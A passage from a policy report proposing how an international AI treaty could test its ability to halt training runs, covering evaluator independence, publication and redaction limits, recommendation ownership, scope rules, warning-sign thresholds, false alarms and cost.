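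Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary, and OpenAI decides for itself whether a release needs outside testing. A treaty should not copy this weakness in the companies' arrangements, because a halt exercise needs a scope that the tested party cannot change alone. For highly capable models, Anthropic wants at least one reviewer who is expert, candid and disinterested. Under a treaty, governments other than the one under test could approve the evaluator.

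A mixed team of evaluators would probably be most credible for a real stop. An American and a Chinese evaluator, for example, could each write down a grade before seeing the other's. If they disagreed, the secretariat would publish both grades, because a forced compromise could hide the most important finding.

### What to publish, and when

RAND published its scenario and findings, but the American cybersecurity agency did not disclose the specific incident it simulated. A halt programme could not be as open as RAND, because its results would come from real sites. A report that inspectors had missed 2,000 chips, for example, would help anyone planning to cheat.

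The secretariat could still publish how many sites it tested, how many failed, and the median time needed to stop a run. With only two site tests a quarter, readers could easily guess from quarterly figures who had failed, so yearly figures would be safer. Mengesha similarly suggests that scenarios could be widely available while the organisations' response plans remained restricted.

The full report needs stricter rules. The AI companies' policies allow redactions to protect sensitive details, which is a reasonable starting point, but a treaty should set limits:

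- The tested party could redact details such as the layout of a site, but not the grade or the existence of a fault.
- Evaluators would state how many passages the party had removed and whether the public version still supported their conclusions.
- The party could ask for a delay of up to 90 days to repair a dangerous fault. The secretariat would publish when the time ran out, even if the fault remained, but could leave out details that would help someone exploit it.

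The fixed limit matters because each request for delay is often reasonable on its own. Without a fixed limit, a government could obtain four reasonable extensions and keep the report private for a year. A dangerous fault might take longer than 90 days to repair, but withholding the technical details deals with most of the risk of publishing before then. The public mainly needs to know that a serious fault exists and the deadline for fixing it.

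Publication may also make evaluators and staff less candid. The EU's voluntary code for AI developers states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). A halt agreement could apply the same principle to exercises. It could also keep separate counts of the faults staff report themselves and the faults evaluators find.

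### Who owns each recommendation

Every recommendation should include the one office responsible, a deadline, and the evidence that would show the work was complete. The European Commission's exercises produced hundreds of recommendations without this information. Shamir and colleagues' summary lists six priorities, including agreed thresholds for a crisis and independent technical evaluation, but assigns none of them to a particular office. This is understandable, because a research organisation cannot give orders to a ministry. Parties to a halt could give such orders within their own governments.

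An office should be able to reject a recommendation, since evaluators can be wrong or ask for something too expensive. It would have to explain the rejection by the deadline, and the recommendation would still count as not carried out. Otherwise officials could improve the closure rate by rejecting difficult work.

Evidence that a fault has been fixed should come from another test wherever possible. A site that fails could have a second, unannounced inspection within six months, in addition to the random draw. If the fault were in a government's decision-making, the panel would put the same problem into the next tabletop exercise, using a different scenario.

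### Who may narrow the scope

This rule may matter most, because a party that can remove the hard parts of an exercise can get around all the other rules. In AST-5, the IEA's largest member persuaded the other members to make several demanding elements optional. A halt agreement could be even more vulnerable, because under Scher and colleagues' proposal the United States and China would be the first members of its governing council. The two states with the most to hide would therefore also control the exercises.

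The agreement could make it easy to add an event and difficult to remove one. The panel could add events on its own authority. A government that wanted to remove one would have to explain why in writing, win a vote it took no part in, and accept that the event would return automatically after a year. On a council of only two members, this voting rule would give each a veto over the other's requests. That is useful unless both want an easier exercise, so the secretariat should also publish each request and the result.

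The field moves so fast that a rigid rule could keep requiring a test that new training methods had made pointless. Organisers should therefore be allowed to drop an exercise, but only if they name a replacement that tests the same ability. OpenAI would have failed this requirement in 2025, because attacking a model's safeguards does not test how managers behave under commercial pressure.

These rules could not stop a powerful government from leaving the agreement or ignoring a vote, but they would prevent it from quietly weakening the programme and still claiming to have passed.

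### Warning signs

Organisers need to detect decay before a real emergency exposes it. The thresholds proposed below rest on judgement, because no study shows where the limits should be. Crossing one should lead to a public review within three months.

| Warning sign | Proposed threshold |
|---|---|
| No surprise | No unannounced site test for two quarters in a row |
| No real stop | 18 months since the last one in any leading AI country |
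| Token participation | Deputies fill more than a third of the decision-making roles |
| Scenarios may be too easy | Three large exercises in a row without a serious fault |
| Late results | A report more than 30 days past its deadline |
| Poor follow-up | Less than 70 per cent of recommendations carried out after a year, or no figure available |
| Pressure on the scope | The same government asks twice in three years to remove the same event |

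These signs can give false alarms. If a well-prepared organisation has a 70 per cent chance of getting through each exercise without a serious fault, it will get through three in a row about a third of the time. Three good results are a reason to try a harder scenario, but they don't prove that anyone has been avoiding one. The threshold for missing figures should be stricter, because a secretariat that cannot calculate its closure rate has already lost track of the work.

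### Secrecy

Governments and companies may object that evaluators would learn too much about their data centres. Scher and colleagues accept that verifying a halt could leak sensitive information. But under their proposal, inspectors would already have regular access to the chips, so an exercise would reveal little more about the equipment and would mainly show how well the staff respond.

Response times can be sensitive too, since a rival might exploit a slow response. The evaluators need to know when training stopped, but not what the model was learning or how the company designed it. If the agreement gives inspectors no access to the sites, the objection that exercises reveal sensitive information is much stronger, and so is the doubt about whether anyone could verify a halt at all.

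### Rivalry

A six-hour exercise takes up less than 0.1 per cent of a year, and Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to catch up. Anthropic argues in its 2026 policy that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose influence. This is a serious argument against a long pause by one company, but it has little force against an exercise this short.

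Governments may still refuse to go first. The secretariat could reduce this problem by testing sites from the two sides in pairs. If six of the 12 invented sites were American and six Chinese, it could draw one from each group every quarter. Each site's chance of going untested for two years would still be 23 per cent, so the pairing would not reduce coverage.

China already has some basis for taking part. Zhang and colleagues report that its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines from the same year set out how providers of generative AI services should prepare for and respond to emergencies. Zhang and colleagues add that China's AI rules mainly address harmful content and security, and that its measures to prepare for catastrophes are underdeveloped. Chinese officials would recognise the idea of an AI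 emergency exercise, but this evidence does not show that they would accept foreign evaluators.

### False alarms

Someone could mistake an exercise for a real halt, or a real alert for an exercise. Each exercise message should carry a code the recipient can check, and any party should be able to end the exercise at once by declaring a real emergency. These precautions make the exercise less realistic, but an accidental international crisis would be much worse.

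If every scenario ends with a halt, players will learn that halting is always the right answer, much as nuclear plant staff learned to expect a radioactive release in every exercise. At least one large exercise in four should therefore simulate a false alarm, caused by a faulty evaluation or a misread power meter, in which the right decision is to investigate and let training continue. Mengesha warns that false positives weaken confidence in safety rules and create pressure to relax them, so players should also learn how to correct a false positive quickly and explain it in public.

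In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) responds to reports of AI companies' own disaster planning. Lawson argues that for decades people in cybersecurity have presented catastrophe as inevitable, and the news media have treated frightening scenarios as evidence of a threat. A halt exercise could be misused in the same way. Organisers should say plainly that a scenario tests the response and is not a forecast, and they should not cite the number of imaginary casualties when they ask for money.

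### Cost

In the invented case, a yearly stop in each of two countries would cost $3.6 million, or $5.1 million with the restart losses. Running 100,000 chips for a year at the same rate costs about $2.6 billion, so the cost of the stops should not be decisive for the largest companies. A small developer might find even a short stop expensive. The parties could share the cost through a common fund, so that a company would not lose money just because the secretariat chose its site.

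Skilled people's time may be harder to spare. The engineers who would have to stop a run also keep it working, and the evaluators need knowledge that AI companies pay well for. Oil companies asked for longer intervals between the IEA's tests partly because of the expense, and AI companies would probably do the same. If the parties had to cut something, they could shorten the ministers' tabletop exercise or use smaller training runs in some years. They should keep the surprise inspections, which take a few people a few hours and are the least demanding way to find out whether anyone at a site still knows how to stop a run.
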